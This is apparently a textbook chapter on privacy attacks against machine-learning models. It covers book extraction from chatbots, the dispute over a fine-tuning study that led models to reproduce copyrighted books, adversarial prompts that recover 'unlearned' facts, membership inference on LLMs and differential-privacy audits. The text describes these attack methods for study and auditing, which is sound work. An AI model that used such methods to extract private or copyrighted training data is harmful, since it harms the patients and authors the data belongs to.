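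Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing training text, and the amount that can be extracted from them varies widely. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots that were available in 2025 and recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

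### Whether reproduction is evidence at all

Some researchers doubt that extraction shows memorisation. In 2025, Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues retrained a model without the passages that overlapped with their test texts, and it could still complete some of those texts word for word. John Morris and colleagues argued the same year that people can prompt a model to produce almost any string, so an output alone is weak evidence of what the model has stored.

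Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues accept that models reproduce unseen text, which is why their test needs controls. But they reply that some of the supposedly unseen texts in these studies had near-copies in the training data, so the models may have memorised them. They also think the conclusion is too broad, because a tester can measure how readily a model reproduces unseen text, and some training passages are many orders of magnitude more probable than that baseline.

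The objection holds for extraction claims that lack a baseline or rest on short matches. It is much weaker when the model readily produces a long passage but fails on matched controls. Even then, a model that completes Ms. K's letter may have learned the text from a near-copy in another file, so deleting the original might not help.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuning can make leading models reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then tested them on 81 books excluded from the fine-tuning. They divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, gave the model a summary of each excerpt about half its length, and collected 100 outputs per excerpt. They counted a word in the book as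 covered if it was part of a run of five or more words that also appeared in an output, wherever in the book the run occurred. They did not count words in runs of five or more that also appeared in the prompt.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the longest copies, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are real extraction, but rejects the coverage figures.

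- The matches are too short. The field usually requires 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter runs often occur by chance. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.
- The prompts may leak the answer. If a summary says that Frodo went to the marsh with his companion Sam, a model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised the sentence. The filter misses this because the prompt doesn't contain five of those words in a row.
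- The study has no controls from books published after the models' training. Without them, nobody can tell how much coverage the procedure would find in a book that the model never saw.

As a control, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on computer-generated stories. The models then copied few long passages, but GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4%. Cooper points out that the same level of coverage can't count as almost no extraction in a control and as memorisation of a fifth of the book elsewhere.

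The current version of the study addresses some of these objections by breaking down the covered words by the length of the run that contains them. When the models had been fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but about 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. These longer runs therefore covered roughly 3% of a book on average. The share varied widely between books, and in GPT-4o's outputs such runs covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*.

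Liu and colleagues also compared books with outputs that the models had written for unrelated books. Chance matches covered 11.1% of a book on average, about a third of the 35.2% coverage when they fine-tuned and tested models on the same author. This control accounts for common phrases but not for text leaked by the prompt, because the prompts described different books. Liu and colleagues checked for such leakage and found almost no correlation between how many words a summary shared with the original and how long the copies were. But they measured only the longest match for each excerpt, while Cooper's concern is with short matches.

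A control that ran the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would settle the question. Until someone runs it, the long copies are good evidence that the models memorised large parts of some books, but the 85–90% figure is not a reliable measure of how much they memorised.

### Extraction as evidence in court

These measurements matter to lawsuits over whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. In 2025, US judges ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. A German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that text memorised in a model and text it outputs can both be infringing copies. That case was under appeal in January 2026. An English court found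 no infringement in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, reasoning that the image generator didn't store its training data.

Lawyers are therefore now looking for extraction results. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) describes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as one attempt to supply the evidence of market harm that was missing in *Kadrey*. Cooper says he published his critique because current and prospective plaintiffs had told him they wanted to cite the study.

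The relevant measurement depends on the legal question. If the question is whether the model's weights contain a copy of a book, a matched comparison can be evidence even when nobody could extract the text. Liu and colleagues, who include a law professor, argue that this question matters internationally, because a company that trained its model in a permissive country might still be liable wherever it distributes a model that contains copies.

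To show that users can obtain a book from a model, a tester has to show that a realistic number of attempts will produce it. Showing harm to sales also requires that the output be a plausible substitute for the book. The near-complete Harry Potter copies might be plausible substitutes. Cooper argues that the fragments in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* are not, since a user would need the book itself to write the prompts and put the fragments in order. Cooper also estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs cost at least $11,500, or well over $100 per book.

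### Checking whether a model has deleted something

Extraction can also test whether a developer has removed information from a model. If Ms. K asks the hospital to delete her letters, the hospital can retrain its language model without them, but this may be expensive. The alternative is machine unlearning, which modifies a trained model or its prompts so that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on the data.

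Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested six unlearning methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) using TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers train a model on facts about invented authors and then try to remove some of those facts. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. In Microsoft's account of the study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Hughes (2026) says that models that pass the standard tests can still reveal the information when researchers change the questions.

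According to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, adversarial prompts recovered the target information in 87.5% of attempts on a model without any unlearning. They still succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts after each of the four unlearning methods that change the model's weights. The other two methods change only the prompt, so the information stays in the weights.

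These rates should also be compared with those of a model that never trained on the invented authors, since a tester wants to know whether the modified model still reveals more. A model that never saw these authors should answer almost no open questions about their lives correctly, but it could get a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Multiple-choice prompts succeeded in 45% to 70% of attempts, so guessing may explain part of that result but not all of it.

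A failed extraction is weak evidence of deletion. Questions in seven languages other than English recovered anything in only 33 of 1,116 attempts, but English prompts could still recover most of the information. A hospital that tested only in those seven languages might have wrongly concluded that unlearning had worked.

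## Testing membership in large language models

A model that never reproduces Ms. K's discharge letter may still have been trained on it. A membership test could in principle detect this, because it relies on any difference in how the model responds to the letter. But on the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, most such tests have done little better than guessing, and many reported successes came from badly chosen test data.

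### Why the usual test is hard to run

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge general collection of text, usually in a single pass, whereas the image classifiers in earlier sections were trained on each photograph many times. Each document therefore usually changes the weights only once, among millions or billions of others, and later updates can overwrite its effect. The strongest attacks also require training shadow models, and few testers can afford to pretrain even one large model.

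Members are also hard to distinguish from non-members in text because unseen documents often share word sequences with the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a random test set that the models never saw. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the test set's medical papers also appeared in the training data, as did 77% of those in its computer code.

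The opposite problem arises when a tester's copy differs slightly from the training text. Duan and colleagues replaced one token at random in documents the model had trained on. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of non-members, their attack flagged fewer than 1% of the altered copies as members. An altered copy of Ms. K's letter would still contain nearly everything private in the original, yet the test would classify it as a non-member.

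### Attacks without shadow models

Duan and colleagues tested five attacks that avoid training shadow models.

- The loss attack treats a low loss as a sign of membership, as it does for classifiers.
- The reference attack subtracts the loss of another existing language model, so that text which any model finds easy doesn't look like a member.
- The compression attack divides the loss by the text's length after compression, because repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict.
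- Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that unseen text contains more tokens that the model finds very unlikely.
- The neighbourhood attack compares the text's loss with the average loss of slightly altered copies.

When members and non-members were drawn at random from the whole Pile, the reference attack had an AUC of 0.56 against the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. The other four attacks scored between 0.51 and 0.52. The attacks did clearly better only on computer code, with AUCs of up to 0.72. In a separate family of models, they worked better when the models had trained for more epochs.

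### Telling old text from new

Other researchers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 for similar attacks. They often didn't know what their target models had trained on, so they used older documents as likely members and documents written after the training data ended as non-members. When Duan and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia, replacing the random non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the reference attack's AUC against the same model rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

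Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that such a score is poor evidence of leakage. They built "blind" attacks that never query the model, and these beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined. One set, WikiMIA, has members from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards. Checking whether all the dates in a passage fell before 2023 found 52% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, more than the best attack that queries the model. A classifier that used only which words appeared in a passage found 95%.

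| Test set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 | Pages on events from 2023 onwards | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published from 2023 onwards | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site before February 2019 | Old books added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
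| LAION-MI | English image captions | Captions machine-translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Research papers from February 2023 | Research papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of these researchers had worked hard to match members and non-members. The Gutenberg books all dated from 1850 to 1910, but the website had changed some of its links from .htm to .html, and the blind attack exploited differences like this. In the caption data, stray Russian letters appeared mostly in members, because the program that translated the non-members rarely produced them. A real attack on such data might still use information from the model, but we can't tell from its score.

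Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, found the same flaw in six test sets that more than ten papers had used. They propose four ways to run a sound test:

- Use open models whose developers held back a random test set.
- Insert random, unique sequences into the training data.
- Fine-tune a model on a random part of a smaller dataset.
- If only existing data is available, correct for the differences between the groups, for example by comparing documents from just before and just after the model's cutoff date.

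Even with a random split, removing non-members that overlap with the training data can bias the test, because the remaining non-members are less like the members. Duan and colleagues demonstrated this by keeping only non-members with little overlap, which raised the compression attack's AUC on code from 0.69 to 0.91. They advise against doing so in practice. Meeus and colleagues warn that milder deduplication may also have skewed MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues released.

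### Four thousand language models

Near-random results could mean that the attacks were weak or that pretrained models leak little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this by training the shadow models that had required too much compute for others. They pretrained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million documents, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

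The attack was LiRA, applied to each document's loss. It used 128 reference models because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. RMIA did better than LiRA with 4 to 16 reference models, but LiRA did better with more.

In the main experiment, each model trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computation efficiently.

| Parameters | AUC |
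|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Every attack beat guessing, but none reached an AUC of 0.7, and risk didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. The larger models in this experiment also had more training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained every size on the same 8.3 million documents, the larger models leaked more.

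Repeated training on the same data mattered more. Membership inference against a model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset. When the same architecture trained twice on half the data, the AUC rose to 0.744, although the total amount of training was the same. But the TPR at very low FPRs did not improve, so the attack was no better at identifying members with confidence. Training a larger model for ten epochs raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

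Documents that the model saw late in training were more exposed, probably because it had less time to forget them. The most exposed documents also tended to be long. For many other documents, the attack had close to a 50% chance of being correct, and its verdict could change with the random order of the training data.

Hayes and colleagues then calculated the probability of extracting each of the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores, 713 of which were members, using a 50-token prefix and suffix. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the easiest member. They found no correlation between membership inference risk and extraction risk.

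Suppose that training on a letter raises the probability that a model will generate a particular passage from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰. A membership test can detect a change that large, but the model will still practically never generate the passage. A tester therefore can't use a failed extraction to rule out membership, or a successful membership test to predict extraction.

Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting, but the models could leak more than their attack detects. The attack reduces each document to a single loss, and Rossi and colleagues found that this can miss most of the leakage. Hayes and colleagues' largest model is also far smaller than current commercial ones.

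### New attacks and their controls

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) proposed an attack that changes the model instead of only querying it. The attack assumes that a model can relearn a text it has seen more easily than it can learn a new one.

1. The attacker gives the model the opening of a document and collects several continuations.
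2. The attacker scores each continuation by its similarity to the real one or to any of several decoys from other documents, whichever is closest. The decoys limit how much the model can learn about the real text from the scores.
3. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to update the model, and repeats the process.
4. The attacker generates new continuations and measures how closely they match the real one. A close match suggests membership.

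A refined version also uses the model's original token probabilities to set the weight given to the real text. Its AUCs depend heavily on the choice of non-members.

| Test data | Non-members | Active reconstruction | Best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Papers from after the training data ended | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| BookMIA | Books published from 2023 onwards | 0.784 | 0.736 |
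| Wikipedia articles | Versions from the other side of the cutoff date | 0.606 | 0.543 |
| Olympiad maths problems, used in fine-tuning | Random held-out problems | 0.705 | 0.703 |

The score of 0.924 could largely reflect the papers' dates. On BookMIA, the new attack scored well below the 0.914 that Das and colleagues got without querying a model. It had a small lead over the other attacks on the Wikipedia test, which removes much of the difference in subject matter by comparing versions of the same articles. In the only test with a random split, it did no better than the reference attack.

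*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internal attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on the others, to train a classifier that separates known members from non-members. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.996 on WikiMIA, but one trained on labelled examples from that dataset could learn to separate old text from new rather than members from non-members.

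On MIMIR, Zaree and colleagues' AUCs ranged from about 0.7 for web pages to nearly 1 for code and maths problems. This looks like better evidence, because MIMIR started from a random split. But a simple attack based on perplexity, which is a rescaled loss, also scored 0.86 to 0.88 on the maths problems. Duan and colleagues' loss attack had scored 0.49 on the same kind of problem, against models of the same three sizes. The gap suggests that Zaree and colleagues' non-members were easier to identify. Running a blind classifier on the same records would help to show how much of the score came from the model.

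### Proving that a model trained on your text

A newspaper that sues an AI company has to convince a judge that the model trained on its articles, and a membership test with a good average score isn't enough for that. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a membership test can't provide this proof, because nobody can establish its false positive rate (FPR). The relevant FPR is the probability that the test would flag an article if the company had trained the same model without it. To measure it, the newspaper would have to retrain the model many times without the article, but it has neither the full training data nor the money.

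Measuring how often the test flags newer articles doesn't solve the problem, even if those articles are otherwise similar. Zhang and colleagues imagine an article that the model wasn't trained on, where its loss is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half. The loss on every other unseen article is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would falsely accuse the company in half of the runs, but its measured FPR on the other articles would be zero.

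Meeus and colleagues suggest using only articles from just before and just after the cutoff date, which removes most of the difference in dates. But the result then covers only articles from that short period. The company may also have copied the newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, in which case none of those articles are members even though older ones are.

Another proposal is to compare a published text with versions that the author could have published instead. Zhang and colleagues test the idea by imagining that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still assign the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. Publishing a text changes the rest of the internet, so the unpublished version is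 not a fair control.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The newspaper can hide a random canary in each article, such as a nine-digit number in the web page's code, and later run the exposure test on it. The newspaper does not need to retrain the model, because its random choice of number determines the FPR. A number that the model never saw has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000 of the billion possible numbers. A watermark works similarly, using a random key to favour certain words throughout the text. The publisher must apply either method before the company collects the data.

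The remaining kind of evidence is verbatim extraction. Zhang and colleagues estimate its FPR as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For a long passage and a short prompt, this ratio is close to zero. The estimate assumes that the continuations are about equally likely, which fails for short or predictable text, such as the previous section's 10-token matches.

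Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already imagined such a court case. They found that attacks often mislabel non-members that closely resemble a member, so an accused company could discredit an auditor by testing the attack on such records. They conclude that the attacks can identify a memorised group of similar records, but can't reliably determine which of them the model was trained on.

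One response is to broaden what counts as a member. Yin and colleagues also consider "soft membership", which includes paraphrases and other equivalent copies, and argue that false positives then matter less. This suits a developer checking whether exam questions leaked into a model's training data, since a paraphrased question can inflate the model's score too. It doesn't help a newspaper that has to show that a developer copied the newspaper's own article.

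Another approach, dataset inference, tests a whole collection at once, combining weak evidence from many documents. But Wu and Cao (2025) warn in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* that irrelevant differences between the suspected collection and the comparison texts can cause many false positives.

Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies to the matched comparison in the previous section, where the false-positive rate is calculated over different passages rather than retrained models. The objection to that comparison is weaker when a long passage is many orders of magnitude more probable under the model than any control. It doesn't apply to a hospital auditing its own model, because the hospital can choose at random which records to train on.

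### Models fine-tuned on private data

The hospital would probably fine-tune an existing model on its own letters rather than pretrain one. Fine-tuning usually leaks more because the dataset is much smaller, the model may see each letter several times, and the letters come last in training. According to Duan and colleagues, earlier studies that reported successful attacks often used models trained for more than ten epochs.

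The hospital can also test such a model properly, because it can hold back a random set of letters and train shadow models by fine-tuning the same public model, which takes far less computation than pretraining. The public model is a convenient reference if its training data did not include the letters.

Yin and colleagues' olympiad experiment shows how much the reference can matter. The member problems made up about 10% of the fine-tuning dataset, and the reference was the original pretrained model. The reference attack had an AUC of 0.703, well above both the 0.537 of the plain loss attack and the 0.56 that Duan and colleagues found for pretraining data. A hospital that ran only the loss attack would have seen little sign of leakage.

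## Turning attack results into a lower bound on ε

The proven ε of a model trained with DP-SGD holds only if the proof is correct and the software follows it. A tester can check this ε by attacking the trained models, because differential privacy limits how well any membership test can do. If a test does better than the claimed ε allows, the true ε must be larger. This check is a privacy audit, and its result, the audited ε, is the smallest ε compatible with the attack's measured success at a stated statistical confidence.

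### The limit that ε places on every test

Let D be a dataset without Ms. K's record and D′ the same dataset with it. A membership test assigns every possible trained model to one of two answers, "member" or "non-member". Let S be the set of models that get the answer "member". If the hospital trained on D′, the probability that its model is in S is the test's TPR. If it trained on D, that probability is the FPR. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, including S, so

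TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Both rates describe one record over many training runs, not many people and one model.

The definition also covers the models outside S, and it still holds when D and D′ swap places. The probability of the answer "non-member" is 1 − FPR without the record and 1 − TPR with it, which gives a mirrored inequality for the errors on members:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Suppose the FPR is 0.1% and δ is 0.00001. No test can have a TPR above 0.27% at ε = 1, or above 5.5% at ε = 4. At ε = 8, the first inequality gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing. The mirrored inequality still requires the test to miss at least 0.03% of members, so the limit is 99.97%.

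### The audit step by step

Solving the two inequalities for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)),

and the larger of the two values is the better bound. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this relationship to audit DP-SGD. A careful audit has seven steps.

1. The tester chooses two neighbouring datasets, usually a standard dataset and a copy with one extra record. "Neighbouring" must mean the same as in the proof.
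2. The tester chooses the extra record, the canary, to be as easy to detect as possible. This is fair because the guarantee covers every possible record.
3. The tester trains many models on each dataset, with the settings of the training run under audit, and gives each model a score, such as its loss on the canary.
4. The tester uses some of these models to find the score threshold that best separates models trained with the canary from those trained without it.
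5. The tester applies that threshold to the remaining models and counts the true and false positives.
6. The tester replaces the measured TPR with a lower confidence limit and the measured FPR with an upper one.
7. The tester puts these limits into the two inequalities and reports the larger result as the audited ε.

Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models on each dataset to set the threshold and another 500 on each for the counts.

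Suppose a tester fixes the attack's threshold, then trains 1,000 new models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The attack flags 500 of the models trained with the canary and 10 of those trained without it. The measured TPR is 50% and the FPR is 1%, so the naive estimate of ε is ln(0.50/0.01), or about 3.9.

But with only ten false positives, chance could affect the measured FPR substantially. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates confidence limits from the binomial distribution, which describes counts of this kind. If the true FPR were 1.83%, a count of ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 1.83% is the upper limit. The corresponding lower limit for the TPR is 46.9%. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The audited ε is ln(46.9 / 1.83), or about 3.2. The δ of 0.00001 is too small to change this result noticeably.

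This result would refute a developer's claim that ε is 2. At an FPR of 1.83%, an ε of 2 allows a TPR of at most 13.5%, far below 46.9%. The result is compatible with a claim of 4 or 8 but doesn't confirm either, since a better attack might have given a higher bound.

### What a perfect attack can certify

The number of training runs also limits how large the audited ε can be. Suppose the attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without it. The FPR could still be as high as 0.37%, because an attack with that FPR would have a 2.5% chance of producing no false positives in 1,000 runs. The TPR could likewise be as low as 99.63%, so the audited ε is ln(99.63 / 0.37), or about 5.6. The same audit would give 5.6 even for a model with no privacy protection.

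Certifying an ε of 8 this way would take about 11,000 error-free runs on each side, and an ε of 10 about 81,000. Even 1,000 can take a lot of compute. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) used 3,000 GPU-hours to test its simplest attack on three small datasets.

### Stronger canaries and stronger attackers

Early audits gave lower bounds far below the proven ε, only partly because they used too few runs. Jagielski and colleagues audited a small neural network trained on shopping records with a proven ε of 4, and got a lower bound of 0.04 from an ordinary membership attack. They got a higher bound by poisoning the training data, which means adding records designed to change the model in a recognisable way.

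DP-SGD limits the length of every gradient, so a canary's gradient has to point in an unusual direction, and making it very large helps little. Jagielski and colleagues found the direction in which the ordinary records varied least, placed the canary there and gave it the label that the model considered least likely. In some tests they inserted up to eight copies and divided the resulting bound by the number of copies. On the shopping data, the audited ε rose from 0.04 to 0.46.

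The bounds also depended on the random initial weights. For models trained on photographs of clothing with a proven ε of 16, the audited ε was between 2.2 and 2.4 when every model started from the same weights, but between 0.1 and 0.7 with the usual random start. DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights, so an audit that fixes them is still valid.

Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker more and more of the powers that the proof allows.

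1. The attacker adds a random record from the same population and sees only the final model's loss on it.
2. The attacker designs the record so that models trained without it will get it badly wrong.
3. The attacker also sees the model after every training step.
4. The attacker replaces the canary with a new one at each step, chosen for its effect on the current model.
5. The attacker inserts a gradient directly into the updates and hides it in the weights that training changes least.
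6. The attacker also chooses the other records and the training settings, so that almost nothing except the canary and the noise affects the updates.

On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4, the weakest attacker had a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2%, which gave an audited ε of 0.31. The strongest attacker gave an audited ε of 3.6. Seeing the intermediate models helped little by itself, but it let the attacker adapt the canary. On the shopping data with a proven ε of 2, the adaptive canary raised the audited ε from 0.25 to 0.37.

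The result of 3.6 shows that the proof is nearly tight, so nobody can prove a much smaller ε for the same algorithm without assuming a weaker attacker. However, an attacker who chooses the whole dataset and sets the learning rate to zero is not a realistic threat to a hospital.

### Gaussian differential privacy

Counting errors directly is also a wasteful way to audit DP-SGD, because the TPR inequality allows for any kind of algorithm. DP-SGD hides records with Gaussian noise, and an auditor can use that fact. Jinshuo Dong and colleagues proposed a version of differential privacy in 2019 that describes such algorithms with a single number, μ. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if every membership test obeys

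TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

at every FPR. This is the earlier formula for LiRA's TPR on one record, with μ as the distance between the means of the "in" and "out" scores in standard deviations.

For δ = 0.00001, an ε of 8 corresponds to a μ of about 1.67. At an FPR of 0.1%, a Gaussian algorithm with this μ allows a TPR of at most 7.8%, while the general inequality for ε = 8 allowed 99.97%. A tester who ran the best possible attack at this FPR and measured its success perfectly would still calculate an ε of only ln 78, or about 4.4. The ratio of TPR to FPR is high enough to give the full ε of 8 only at an FPR of about one in 100 million, and measuring such a low rate takes an enormous number of trials.

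The auditor can instead estimate μ from common events and use the formula to work out what happens at rare ones:

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

For the audit with 500 true and 10 false positives, the confidence limits of 46.9% and 1.83% give μ = −0.08 + 2.09 = 2.01. A second formula converts μ into ε:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At δ = 0.00001, the answer is an ε of about 10. The same counts gave 3.2 with the general inequality.

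The larger figure depends on the assumption that the algorithm's leakage follows the Gaussian curve. Suppose a program prints "yes" with probability 50% if Ms. K's record is in the data and 1% if it isn't. Its true ε is ln 50, or 3.9, because it has no rarer and more revealing outputs. An auditor who saw 500 true and 10 false positives and assumed a Gaussian curve would still report an ε of about 10. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, warn that this extrapolation can inflate the audited ε, and note that several well-known audits with nearly tight results relied on it.

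### From thousands of training runs to two

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) found in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that getting a tight bound in a worst-case test took 100 million observations with the general inequality but only 1,000 with the Gaussian curve.

Nasr and colleagues also reduced the number of training runs to two by treating each training step as a separate observation. At every step, the auditor computes one noisy update without the canary and one with it, then measures how strongly each points in the canary's direction. The canary is a gradient that puts the whole permitted length into a single weight. The auditor calculates a bound for a typical step and combines the steps using the rule that two steps with μ₁ and μ₂ have a joint μ of √(μ₁² + μ₂²). For example, 100 steps with a μ of 0.2 each have a joint μ of 2. Most DP-SGD runs use a random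 batch of records at each step, which makes the curve slightly different from a Gaussian one, so Nasr and colleagues calculated that curve numerically.

The table shows the audited ε for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian column replaces the Clopper-Pearson limits with a method that starts from a neutral assumption about the error rates and updates it with the counts.

| Proven ε | General inequality | DP-SGD's own curve | DP-SGD's own curve, Bayesian |
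|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The Bayesian figures are closer to the proven values, but they quantify uncertainty in a different way, and Nasr and colleagues question whether they count as strict lower bounds. The training data was ordinary CIFAR-10, so a tight audit no longer needed an artificial dataset. It still needed an attacker who sees every update and can insert gradients, as a participant in federated learning might.

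An audit this sensitive can find programming errors. Nasr and colleagues deliberately introduced mistakes into DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 1.27. In one version, the code clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient. Every auditing method detected this error, but only the one based on the Gaussian curve showed that ε was above 35, which gives practically no protection. When they added too little noise, this method detected the error once the true ε reached 1.57, while the others still missed it at 2.17. The audit can't detect mistakes in how the software selects records for a batch, because it tests the noise added at each step.

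A failed audit also doesn't show which part of a program is at fault. To find the fault, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, ran the software on two neighbouring datasets with identical random numbers and compared the intermediate values. They found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries.

### Audits that see only the final model

The hospital will probably release only its finished model. Nasr and colleagues' 2023 study also tested this case, by training 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without it. At a proven ε of 8, the audited ε was about 1.6 for the best combination of model and data, and zero on random images.

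Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much higher values by choosing the initial weights, which they trained without differential privacy on similar data. The model then fitted the ordinary records well from the start, so their gradients were small and the canary, a blank image, stood out. The table shows the average audited ε over five repetitions.

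| Proven ε | Digits, random start | Digits, pretrained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

An attacker could plausibly know or even choose the initial weights if the hospital adapts a public model. The near-zero values at small ε are partly due to the number of runs, because each audit used only 100 models with the canary and 100 without. With so few models, the general inequality can't certify a lower bound above 3.3 even for a perfect attack, so the 6.48 and 4.96 depend on the Gaussian curve. That curve describes what an attacker who sees every update could learn, and the true curve might have a different shape for an attacker who sees only the final model.

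Annamalai and De Cristofaro used every record at every step, which is unusual in practice. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) studied canaries that take part in only some steps. The attacker decides before training which gradients to insert, puts the whole permitted length into a single weight, and then measures how far that weight has moved from its starting value after training. A randomly chosen weight works in a large network, because ordinary records barely affect any one weight, but in a network with only 68 weights the attacker had to simulate the training and pick the weight that moved least.

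When the attacker inserted the gradient at every step, the audited ε matched the proven ε, so hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection to a record that takes part in every step. When the attacker inserted it only at every 5th or 25th step, the audited ε fell below the proven ε because noise accumulated over the steps in between. The gap was larger with the 25-step interval.

To test whether a stronger attacker could close this gap, Cebere and colleagues let the attacker also control how the other records' gradients respond to the canary, which was used only in the first step. When the batches were large compared with the noise, later steps kept pushing the model in the direction the canary had first moved it, and the audited ε stayed at its maximum. With small batches, the audited ε fell and then levelled off above zero. Hiding the intermediate models may therefore help with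 small batches, but the later noise never completely erased the canary's influence.

These audits test the training algorithm rather than measure the risk to a typical patient. The attacker inserts gradients that may not correspond to any real X-ray, although researchers have tampered with initial models so that a chosen record produces nearly this kind of gradient.

### Audits of several released versions

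Many developers update a model and release each new version, which gives an attacker more information. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of all its patients every month and adds 1,000 patients each time. The average covers 49,000 patients in month 49 and 50,000 in month 50. An attacker can multiply each average by its number of patients, subtract the totals, and divide by 1,000 to get the average age of the new patients. If Ms. K joined in month 50, the attacker now has an average over 1,000 people that includes her, instead of one over 50,000.

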